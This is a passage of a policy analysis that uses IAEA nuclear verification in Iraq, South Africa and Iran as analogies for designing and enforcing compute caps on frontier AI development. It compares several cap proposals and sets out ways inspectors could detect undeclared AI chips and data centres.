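| **Samples** | Mostly of the declared material | Also dust, soil and water that may carry traces of secret work |
| **Trade** | Shipments of nuclear material | Also exports of specialised equipment, and imports if the IAEA asks |

The Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements lets inspectors compare independent pieces of evidence. If a country imports parts for a thousand centrifuges but declares only a hundred, inspectors can ask it to explain the difference. The protocol also allows "managed access", under which the host may cover sensitive equipment or restrict a route as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

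More than 140 states have brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force, but adoption is voluntary, so the states that most need inspecting can stay out. Libya had not adopted it when it admitted a secret weapons programme in 2003. Syria had not adopted it either in 2007, when Israel bombed what the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor.

An auditor who visits only an AI company's declared data centres could miss undeclared work, as the inspectors at Tuwaitha did. The remedy for compute would probably be similar: declarations that cover chip production and sales, access to unlisted buildings at short notice, and outside evidence to compare with the company's account. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note that the IAEA uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections, and they propose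 using such images to look for undeclared data centres.

Sampling dust was one of the IAEA's best new tools, because enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find on a wall years later. A training run leaves no comparable trace, so once the chips are being used for other work, an inspector depends on logs. Wasil and colleagues therefore think that visits to data centres could probably reveal forbidden training only if the chips recorded their own activity.

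Chips with trustworthy records would take time to build and install. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes needs special verification hardware in each data centre, plus a separate data centre that both sides trust to analyse the results without revealing secrets. Nobody has yet tried this at scale between rivals. The IAEA needed about six years to get from the discoveries in Iraq to an agreed protocol, and many states took much longer to adopt it.

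### How South Africa proved that it had disarmed

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and began a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk decided to give them up, and engineers had taken the bombs apart and melted down the uranium by the time the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. He did not announce this until March 1993.

The IAEA then had to establish that no bomb or hidden stock of uranium remained. South Africa let inspectors visit any site they reasonably asked for, including former military ones, and speak to people who had worked on the programme. The inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to reconstruct how it had run and estimate how much bomb-grade uranium it had produced. They then compared the estimate with the amount South Africa had handed over. The first comparison left a gap, which they investigated until they were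 satisfied that the records could explain it. They also watched workers fill in two shafts that South Africa had dug in the Kalahari desert for a nuclear test.

The IAEA reported in 1993 that it had found no sign that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. This is weaker than saying that nothing was missing. Some uncertainty about old production figures was unavoidable, and de Klerk's government had destroyed most of the weapon designs before inspectors could see them. Other governments still largely accepted the result.

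In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons, with no inspectors present, and kept poor records. When it later claimed to have none left, it could not prove the claim, and many governments did not believe it. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, although the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. American investigators later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

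AI companies would benefit from keeping good records before any agreement exists. Records that engineers made for their own use are fairly hard to forge afterwards, because they have to match electricity bills, purchase orders and what hundreds of staff remember. A company that began logging its large training runs today could show in 2028 how much compute it used in 2026. If it deleted those logs, it would have no way to prove its figure, even if the figure was accurate.

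South Africa's openness was unusual. The government considered the bombs a liability, wanted to end the country's isolation, and had already ended the programme it was disclosing. An AI company under a cap would still be running the business that its records describe, so each disclosure could help a competitor.

### The 2015 Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. Iran would limit its nuclear work for ten to fifteen years or more, depending on the activity, in exchange for relief from sanctions.

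The most important limits concerned enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power plants and about 90% for weapons. Because the early stages take most of the effort, a country with uranium enriched to 60% has done nearly all the work of reaching 90%.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67% and the country's stock of enriched uranium at about 200 kg. Iran shut down or removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. If Iran broke the limits, other countries would have time to notice and respond.

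Iran also provisionally applied the Additional Protocol. Inspectors used electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously, and monitored uranium mills and centrifuge workshops as well as enrichment plants. If Iran refused them entry to an undeclared site, a committee could settle the dispute, and the whole process was limited to 24 days.

| | Limit | Inspectors' findings up to May 2018 | Estimate for June 2025 |
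|---|---|---|---|
| **Enrichment** | 3.67% | Within the limit | Up to 60% |
| **Enriched uranium** | About 200 kg | Within the limit | About 9,000 kg |
| **Extra access under the Additional Protocol** | Required | In use | Stopped in February 2021 |

In 2016, Iran twice exceeded a separate limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, by less than 1%, and sent the surplus abroad. Otherwise, in its quarterly reports up to the spring of 2018, the IAEA found Iran within the deal's main limits.

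President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. He could withdraw on his own authority because the Senate had never ratified the deal as a treaty. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then exceeded the stockpile and enrichment caps in July 2019. It enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April.

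The monitoring of Iran's declared nuclear programme had worked, but the deal failed because one government decided it was no longer worth having. Iran had given up centrifuges and uranium, and then lost much of what it had received in return. Fear of a similar loss might keep company A from complying with a compute cap, and better inspections would not remove that fear.

Iran had also failed, despite years of enquiries, to explain satisfactorily why inspectors had found traces of uranium at sites it had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for this, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons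 if enriched further.

Iran had to rebuild its stock of uranium and install more centrifuges before it was close to a bomb. An AI company under a 20% ceiling on capabilities would keep all its chips. It could go back to 64% almost overnight by taking chips away from customers, although it would need weeks or months to turn the extra compute into a better model. To provide warning time similar to the Iran deal's, a compute agreement might have to limit the chips themselves or make them slow to convert from one use to another.

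### The return of UN sanctions

The 2015 negotiators also had to decide how to bring back UN sanctions if Iran cheated. The Security Council normally acts by passing a resolution, which any of its five permanent members can veto, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. The negotiators avoided this with a "snapback" clause. Once triggered, it would bring the sanctions back unless the Council voted to keep them suspended.

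Any participant in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach. The earlier UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to stop them. A permanent member could therefore use its veto, which normally blocks sanctions, to restore them.

The United States tried to use the clause in 2020, but most of the Council rejected the attempt because the United States had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief got only four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force on 27 September, according to SunStar's *Iran sanctions reactivated* (2025).

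Snapback worked as designed, restoring UN sanctions over the objections of two permanent Security Council members, Russia and China. It didn't restore the limits on Iran's nuclear work. Iran International reports that in October 2025 Iran, with support from Russia and China, declared that the resolution behind the deal had expired and that all its restrictions had lapsed. Governments have to enforce UN sanctions, so the sanctions are weaker if two major powers regard them as void.

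Iran also reduced its cooperation with inspectors. In September 2025, it had agreed in Cairo on a way to resume full inspections, but it called that agreement void after the sanctions returned. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding answers and access from Iran* reports that Iran formally ended the agreement in November, after the IAEA's board demanded answers about its uranium. A party that has already suffered the full penalty may see little reason to keep the inspectors in. To keep that party cooperating, the other side would have to hold some penalties in reserve or grant relief quickly when the party complied.

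A new war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such report in twenty years. This time any permanent member can veto a Council resolution. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the report and joined Iran in saying it had no legal basis.

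By mid-November inspectors still did not know the location or condition of Iran's enriched uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) quotes the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" more than a year earlier and could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted material. Before June 2025, inspections had taken place almost daily. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports that in the latest quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Talks had also stalled. Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister said the highly enriched uranium had to stay in the country but mentioned a possible "fair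 solution".

Iran says it cannot safely give inspectors access to bombed sites, while the Western powers say no technical obstacle remains. Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, and it argues that it is not obliged to allow full inspections while it faces the threat of further attacks. Other governments will have noticed that inspected sites became targets. A state that thinks of its largest data centres as military assets may hesitate to reveal the centres' locations and layouts to a rival's inspectors.

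Inspectors who lost track of AI chips would face a problem similar to that of the inspectors who lost track of Iran's uranium. The missing chips would matter less with time, because AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, while uranium keeps practically forever. But a model trained on the missing chips would not wear out, and its owner could copy it to any data centre.

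## What should a compute cap limit, and who may change it?

A finished model is easy to copy, so a compute cap does the most good before the model exists. Three recent proposals try to act that early. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban large training runs. The AI Futures Project would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes toward improving capabilities. Dario Amodei would make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

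### A ceiling on each training run

MIRI wants the world to stop developing AI far more capable than people, because its researchers think such a system could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty sorts training runs by size.

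| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

Existing models have a separate limit because nobody can recall them. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published many of them. A treaty could not stop people from running these models, but it could stop companies from improving them with extensive further training.

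Before a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to show the coalition's technical staff its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only training methods on an approved list.

The treaty's ceiling is so low that it would forbid anyone to repeat the training run for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody can predict how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model.

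Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or in one fast network, would have 120 days to move them to a declared site that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision format, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore avoid monitoring fairly easily, but would need a long time to complete a banned run.

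### How better algorithms loosen a fixed ceiling

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a model of a given quality falls by two-thirds each year. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve after one year what once took 3 × 10^24, and after two years what once took 9 × 10^24. More generally, if the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a ceiling of C allows after t years what would have taken C × g^t at the start. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to lower the ceiling to C / g^t.

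The true rate may be higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5 a year, partly by comparing how performance grows with training compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

Companies whose AI systems do part of the research may be improving faster still. METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. METR measured performance on tasks rather than the efficiency of algorithms. But if algorithms also improved at double speed, two years of gains would arrive in one, and the yearly factor would rise from 3 to 3 × 3 = 9.

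| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10^24 run is worth after two years | After three years | Ceiling that holds capability steady after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3.5 times | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^22 |
| 9 times | 8.1 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

In the last row, within two years the ban would have to cover runs almost as small as those the draft now leaves unrestricted.

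The 16-chip limit would also have to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed drops by a factor of 3 each year, the limit would have to be about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to start monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong anyway. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

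For these reasons the draft also restricts research into better training methods and faster AI chips. The compute limit then depends on checking research, which is much harder than checking chips. A few people can work out a new algorithm on a whiteboard, and the coalition would have to find them through interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Scher and colleagues point out that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That makes the job more manageable, but a government could still hide a few dozen of them in a secret team.

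A compute cap may by itself slow algorithmic progress, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments that need compute. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues instead that once AI does the research, a shortage of chips may not slow progress until a late stage. If the first view is right, a cap on research compute slows some of the algorithmic progress that would weaken it. Otherwise, somebody will have to keep tightening the cap.

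### A ceiling on the share spent on capabilities

Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project would let each company use up to 15% of its computing power on capabilities from January 2027. They would not limit the size of any single run, so a company could use its whole share on one enormous run or divide it among thousands of experiments.

To work out its share, a company would classify every job, using both AI and human judgement. A job that makes AI more capable would count towards the 15% even if it also makes AI safer. The company would then divide its capabilities compute by all the compute it has, including idle chips.

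The 64% in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure leaves out another 2% for customer conversations that the company later trains on. The share that has to fall to 15% is therefore 66%, which is a cut by a factor of 4.4.

Like the 20% limit on companies A and B, this cap allows more compute as the fleet grows. If the fleet grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, the company would be back to its original amount of capabilities compute after about 15 months. Better algorithms would let it do more with that compute. Such a cap keeps a company behind where it would otherwise have been but never requires it to stop.

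A company could also exploit a loophole by installing chips and leaving them switched off to raise its allowance, though this would be expensive. A company with a million chips would have to install 200,000 more to raise its allowance from 150,000 to 180,000.

Larsen and Dean "roughly estimate" that a 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* attributes to the AI Futures Project a rule of thumb that gives a rough check on this estimate. Under this rule, ten times the compute makes the explosion about five times faster, so cutting compute by a factor of 4.4 would make it about 2.8 times slower. An explosion that would have taken six and a half months would then take a little over eighteen, a delay of about a year.

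Larsen and Dean did not derive this check themselves, and it ignores the growth of the fleet. It is also sensitive to the rule of thumb. If ten times the compute made research only 2.5 times faster, the same cut would delay the same explosion by about five months. A LessWrong post, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, models a larger cut and warns that its result may be too low, because some advances require a company to restart training from scratch, which takes much longer with fewer chips.

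Larsen and Dean say a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to establish a more durable agreement, and they name MIRI's proposal as one candidate.

### A wait between one model and the next

Amodei's proposal would not limit the amount of compute. It would legally require a wait of 60 to 90 days, a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day trial, which the company may extend over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

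During the wait, the company can continue its research with its older models, so it loses less than the full 90 days. Suppose the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, and the next generation takes 180 days of work with the new model. In the first 90 days, the company uses the old model and completes only 60 days' worth of that work. It then needs another 120 days with the new model, so it finishes on day 210, 30 days later than it would have without the wait.

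A wait of W days sets research back by W × (1 − 1/s) days, where s is how much faster research goes with the new model than with the old. If s were 10, a 90-day wait would set research back by 81 days. The rule therefore slows research only a little while AI is just a helpful assistant, and slows it more as AI takes over the research, which is what Amodei wants from a speed limit.

A wait also limits how many times the loop can repeat. If a company has to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build its successor, it can complete about four such steps a year. With a 14-day wait, it could in principle complete 26.

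But the company can make each step as big as it likes, because the rule doesn't limit the size of the next run. The wait also needs a clear starting point. Companies keep updating their models after the main training run, and a company could claim that each update was too minor to advance the frontier.

### Why delaying training runs alone may not help much

While Anthropic delays its next large run until January, its researchers are still running small experiments. The improvements they find will be ready when the large run begins. A stock of improvements that nobody has yet used at full scale is called a "software overhang".

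Suppose a law banned large training runs for a year but did not restrict research. If a company's algorithms became three times as efficient during that year and its stock of chips became 3.3 times as large, its first run after the ban could have about ten times as much effective compute as its last run before it. Without the ban, the company would probably have trained some models in between, and safety researchers could have learned from those models' failures. The ban would still have delayed the powerful model, but it would arrive with less warning. If the company gave its spare training chips to researchers during the ban, its algorithms might improve faster than usual.

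felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, objects to pauses on similar grounds. They do not buy the most time at the capability levels where time matters most. The post proposes several limits on research compute that change as AI advances, plus a tax on deploying the more capable systems.

Chips can accumulate as well as software. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a proposed deal between the United States and China that would pause software progress from about 2030 while the world kept building chips. Forethought calculates that by 2033 there would be about 100 times as much compute, enough to make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster if the deal collapsed. An explosion that would once have taken a year could then take two weeks. By 2040 it would be roughly 600 times faster and could take a day.

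A 15% cap leaves less of a software overhang because it covers experiments as well as large runs. But on the day the cap ended, a company could multiply its capabilities compute by 4.4 by taking chips away from customers. MIRI's draft is meant to address both kinds of overhang. It would restrict research, and it would let the United States and China limit how many AI chips the world makes each year so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave.

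### A fixed number or a formula?

A fixed number is easy to understand, and everyone can see when it changes, but it goes out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules based on a model's training compute may soon fail to cover the right models, and that regulators may struggle to update them. They would regulate large AI developers as companies instead. The 15% cap partly follows this approach because it applies to a company's whole fleet, although somebody still has to choose the percentage.

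A formula could lower the ceiling without a new decision every year. If the rule divided MIRI's ceiling by three each year, it would fall from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 and then to 1.1 × 10^23. But if the compute needed for a given capability was falling by a factor of nine each year, a run at the ceiling after two years would match a run at nine times the original ceiling at the start. The regulator would have to keep measuring the rate, and whoever measured it would have a lot of power over the cap. Much of the evidence would come from the companies that the cap restrains.

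The formula would also become more burdensome. After four years at a factor of three, it would ban runs that 16 chips can finish in nine days, and universities and small companies would join those demanding relief.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof that a regulator will want to keep to an adaptive limit is a reason to let the cap respond to evidence, but it doesn't settle what should happen when the evidence is unclear and the parties disagree. If the cap is fixed, disagreement favours whoever wants more capable models, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. If the cap falls on a schedule unless the parties agree to hold it, the side that wants more compute has to make its case. A falling cap seems better when the purpose is caution, provided that the parties can hold or raise it when safety research goes well.

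### Should a cap wait for danger, or for rivals?

MIRI's ceiling and the 15% cap would apply from the start, whatever AI systems could do by then. IFP's version of pacing would begin only once a danger threshold was reached. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they want policies with few downsides if the danger never appears, and that they are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. Amodei's wider plan is also partly conditional, since it would require companies to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

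Companies will agree to a conditional cap more readily because they may never have to obey it. But the condition would be met when AI research had become most valuable, and the promise would then be hardest to keep. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause as that moment came closer. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a model can do AI research by itself, a government has to control how people use it as well as how companies train the next one. Monitoring should start before the condition is met, or nobody will know when it has been met.

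Some limits depend on what rivals do. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). Such a clause can support cooperation between companies A and B if each can see what the other is doing. If they can't, either one can use a rumour as an excuse to relax its limits. A better clause would require an outside inspector to confirm B's breach and would let A relax its limits only as far as B had.

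An American cap need not depend on China if ChinaTalk is right that the United States would keep some of its lead. The article cites an IFP estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of months, cutting American compute by a factor of 4.4 would shrink that lead to about six months. Copying would shrink it further, and a lead that small would put pressure on Congress to add an exception for China.

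### Who can change the number?

In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China has the power to change the thresholds. A technical body under a Director-General proposes changes. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either country can veto it.

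Neither government could therefore raise or lower the cap alone. If algorithms kept improving despite the research ban, a fixed cap would allow more capable AI every year, and either government could veto lowering it. The two governments could also agree to loosen the cap, and they have the strongest AI industries to please. The draft recognises that leaders might consider abandoning the agreement for fear that a secret project would beat them.

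Nobody polices the 15% cap yet. Larsen and Dean would start by having companies publish reports, perhaps every two weeks. Companies would first include these in their safety frameworks under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Later, they would include them in financial reports or publish them under a regulation with heavier penalties. Until a law sets the percentage, a company could change it as easily as Anthropic changed its pause pledge, although its rivals would soon see the result.

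A company could also loosen the cap without changing the number. If it relabelled 5% of its compute as safety research, a true share of 20% would appear as 15%. The other two designs have similar weak points. Under MIRI's design, the Director-General could allow runs above the ceiling for uses such as medicine unless a Council member objected, and Amodei's wait would depend on which models count as frontier models.

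Congress would set Amodei's wait, but Tech Trenches notes that his essay names no bill, sponsor or committee. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, or 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives to override a presidential veto. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate. To override President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, they might need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A law would also be hard to repeal once it passed, since opponents would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

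An agency would probably make the everyday decisions. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. It also relays an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who would hold this power. One answer would be to let the agency lengthen the wait but never shorten it below the legal minimum. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei similarly wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed.

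A legal minimum would still need someone willing to enforce it. Tech Trenches describes an earlier draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A president who disliked the law could have prevented its use by telling the department not to go to court.

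## Can chips outside the declared stock be found?

A company with a secret data centre can agree to any of these limits and ignore it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of preventing this into three tasks. Inspectors must keep the chips they already supervise within the rules, bring newly made chips under supervision, and find existing chips that nobody declared. Most of the eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements compared in the paper focused more on the first task than on the other two.

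### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

There is no last resort against hidden chips, because nobody can switch off a data centre they haven't found. Drastic measures would work in two other cases. If inspectors can't tell what supervised chips are doing, they can cut the power to the building. If they lose track of new chips, governments can halt production, because only a handful of factories make them.

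Hidden chips get harder to find as algorithms improve and a dangerous model needs less compute. Inspectors can still watch each supervised chip, although the cost rises as more owners come under the rules. But a small hidden site leaves fewer traces than a large one, and inspectors could mistake it for many more kinds of ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first.

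The research group Epoch AI has tried to trace the world's frontier AI chips from public sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch put the total at 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch placed only 15% of all the chips, about 3 million, in data centres it had identified, partly because it looked only for large ones.

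Investigators could probably trace many of the remaining owners, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, as many as company A owns. These chips may not all be in one place, but their number roughly limits how large any hidden cluster could be.

Smugglers have already moved many chips out of sight. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power. Public allegations cover almost 300,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The owners of smuggled chips would be reluctant to declare them under a new agreement unless it promised amnesty.

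### Looking for the building

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a large one needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but may need an array of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with several towers would look unusual from above.

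| Size of hidden site | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000 H100-equivalents** | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | 3 days |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 290 days |

The last column assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their top speed. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

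Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. The 10 MW figure comes from Joshua Clymer's test of software that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The sample is small, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure rests on this single public study. Intelligence agencies may do better.

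If algorithms improve as fast as MIRI's researchers assume, the treaty's ceiling would have to drop to a ninth of its current level after two years. A thousand hidden chips could then reach the ceiling in about three days, which takes ten thousand chips now. Satellites would probably not detect the thousand chips.

Electricity records provide an independent check, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But a steady 10 MW load could also belong to a paper mill, a university campus or a cryptocurrency mine, and American officials have identified 137 such mines. At 1 MW, large supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses look similar. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation, and its records don't cover a site that generates its own power.

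Deliberate concealment makes all these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

The importance of such a site depends on the cap. Company A may use 200,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research under its 20% ceiling, so 10,000 hidden ones would increase its research compute by 5%. Under MIRI's treaty, the same 10,000 chips could complete a banned training run within a week. A strict ban on training therefore requires a much more thorough search than a ceiling on each company's share.

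### Following chips from the factory

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They expect distributed training to let many data centres act as one, so inspectors looking for one giant building could miss a training run split among several small ones. Chips are also easier to track because they pass through few factories.

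TSMC makes most of the advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could compare these companies' records. Suppose a chip needs eight stacks of memory, the memory makers ship eight million stacks for it, and the packaging plant reports 900,000 finished chips. The inspectors would ask what happened to the other 800,000 stacks. Some would have gone into faulty chips, which the plant should be able to show them.

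Inspectors would follow each finished chip through testing and shipping to a supervised data centre. A government could try to avoid this by building a secret factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider that infeasible for frontier chips today because such factories are too large and complex. It could become feasible if simpler chips were enough for dangerous training, but the factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. The count could also be wrong if a country kept inspectors out of its declared factories, so MIRI's draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor.

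Factory inspections work best for chips not yet made. For existing chips, old production records help establish how many there should be, but inspectors would have to rely on owners' declarations and sales records to learn where the chips went.

### Checking a registry

A chip registry lists each chip's owner and location, and the owner updates it whenever the chip moves or changes hands. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggested a similar system for American exports, in which companies would notify the Commerce Department whenever they exported, re-exported or transferred ownership of a controlled AI chip. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales.

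Such records can reveal discrepancies like the one reported at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to press reports that Epoch quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In its model, Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 went to China. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and that the company says it complies with export rules.

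Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample of the registry instead of every chip. Suppose 1% of the registered chips are missing. The chance that all n chips in a sample are in place is 0.99^n. For n = 230 this is just under 10%, so inspectors have a 90% chance of finding at least one chip missing. If only 0.1% are missing, they need to check about 2,300 chips for the same chance.

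| Share of registered chips missing | Missing from a registry of 20 million | Inspections for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 200,000 | 230 |
| **0.1%** | 20,000 | 2,300 |
| **0.01%** | 2,000 | 23,000 |

The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the size of the registry, so 230 would be enough for one million chips or 20 million. But in a large registry, even a small missing share is a lot of computing power. If the 20,000 chips in the second row were H100s, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half.

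Inspectors have to sample individual chips rather than whole data centres, because missing chips probably come from the same place. Suppose the registry covers 100 data centres of equal size and one of them is empty. Visiting ten centres at random gives inspectors only a 10% chance of finding the empty one. Picking 230 chips at random from the registry raises that chance to 90%, but it means visiting about 90 centres. Inspectors would also need to arrive at short notice and confirm each chip's identity, or an owner could show them the same chip twice. A missing chip doesn't prove cheating, since chips break and owners throw them away, but it would justify a full count.

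This calculation covers only registered chips. Inspectors choose from the list, so they can't choose a chip that isn't on it, however many they inspect. If company B registers a million chips honestly and leaves another 100,000 off the list, the inspectors will find all 230 chips they check where they should be. Nuclear inspectors had this experience in Iraq, where the declared fuel was always in place. A factory count could reveal that 100,000 chips were missing, but inspectors would still have to find them.

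### Checking a chip's location remotely

Regulators could check the location of many registered chips without visiting them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server in a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip sends back cryptographic proof of its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km and can't be in China. A slow reply is harder to interpret because a congested network also causes delays.

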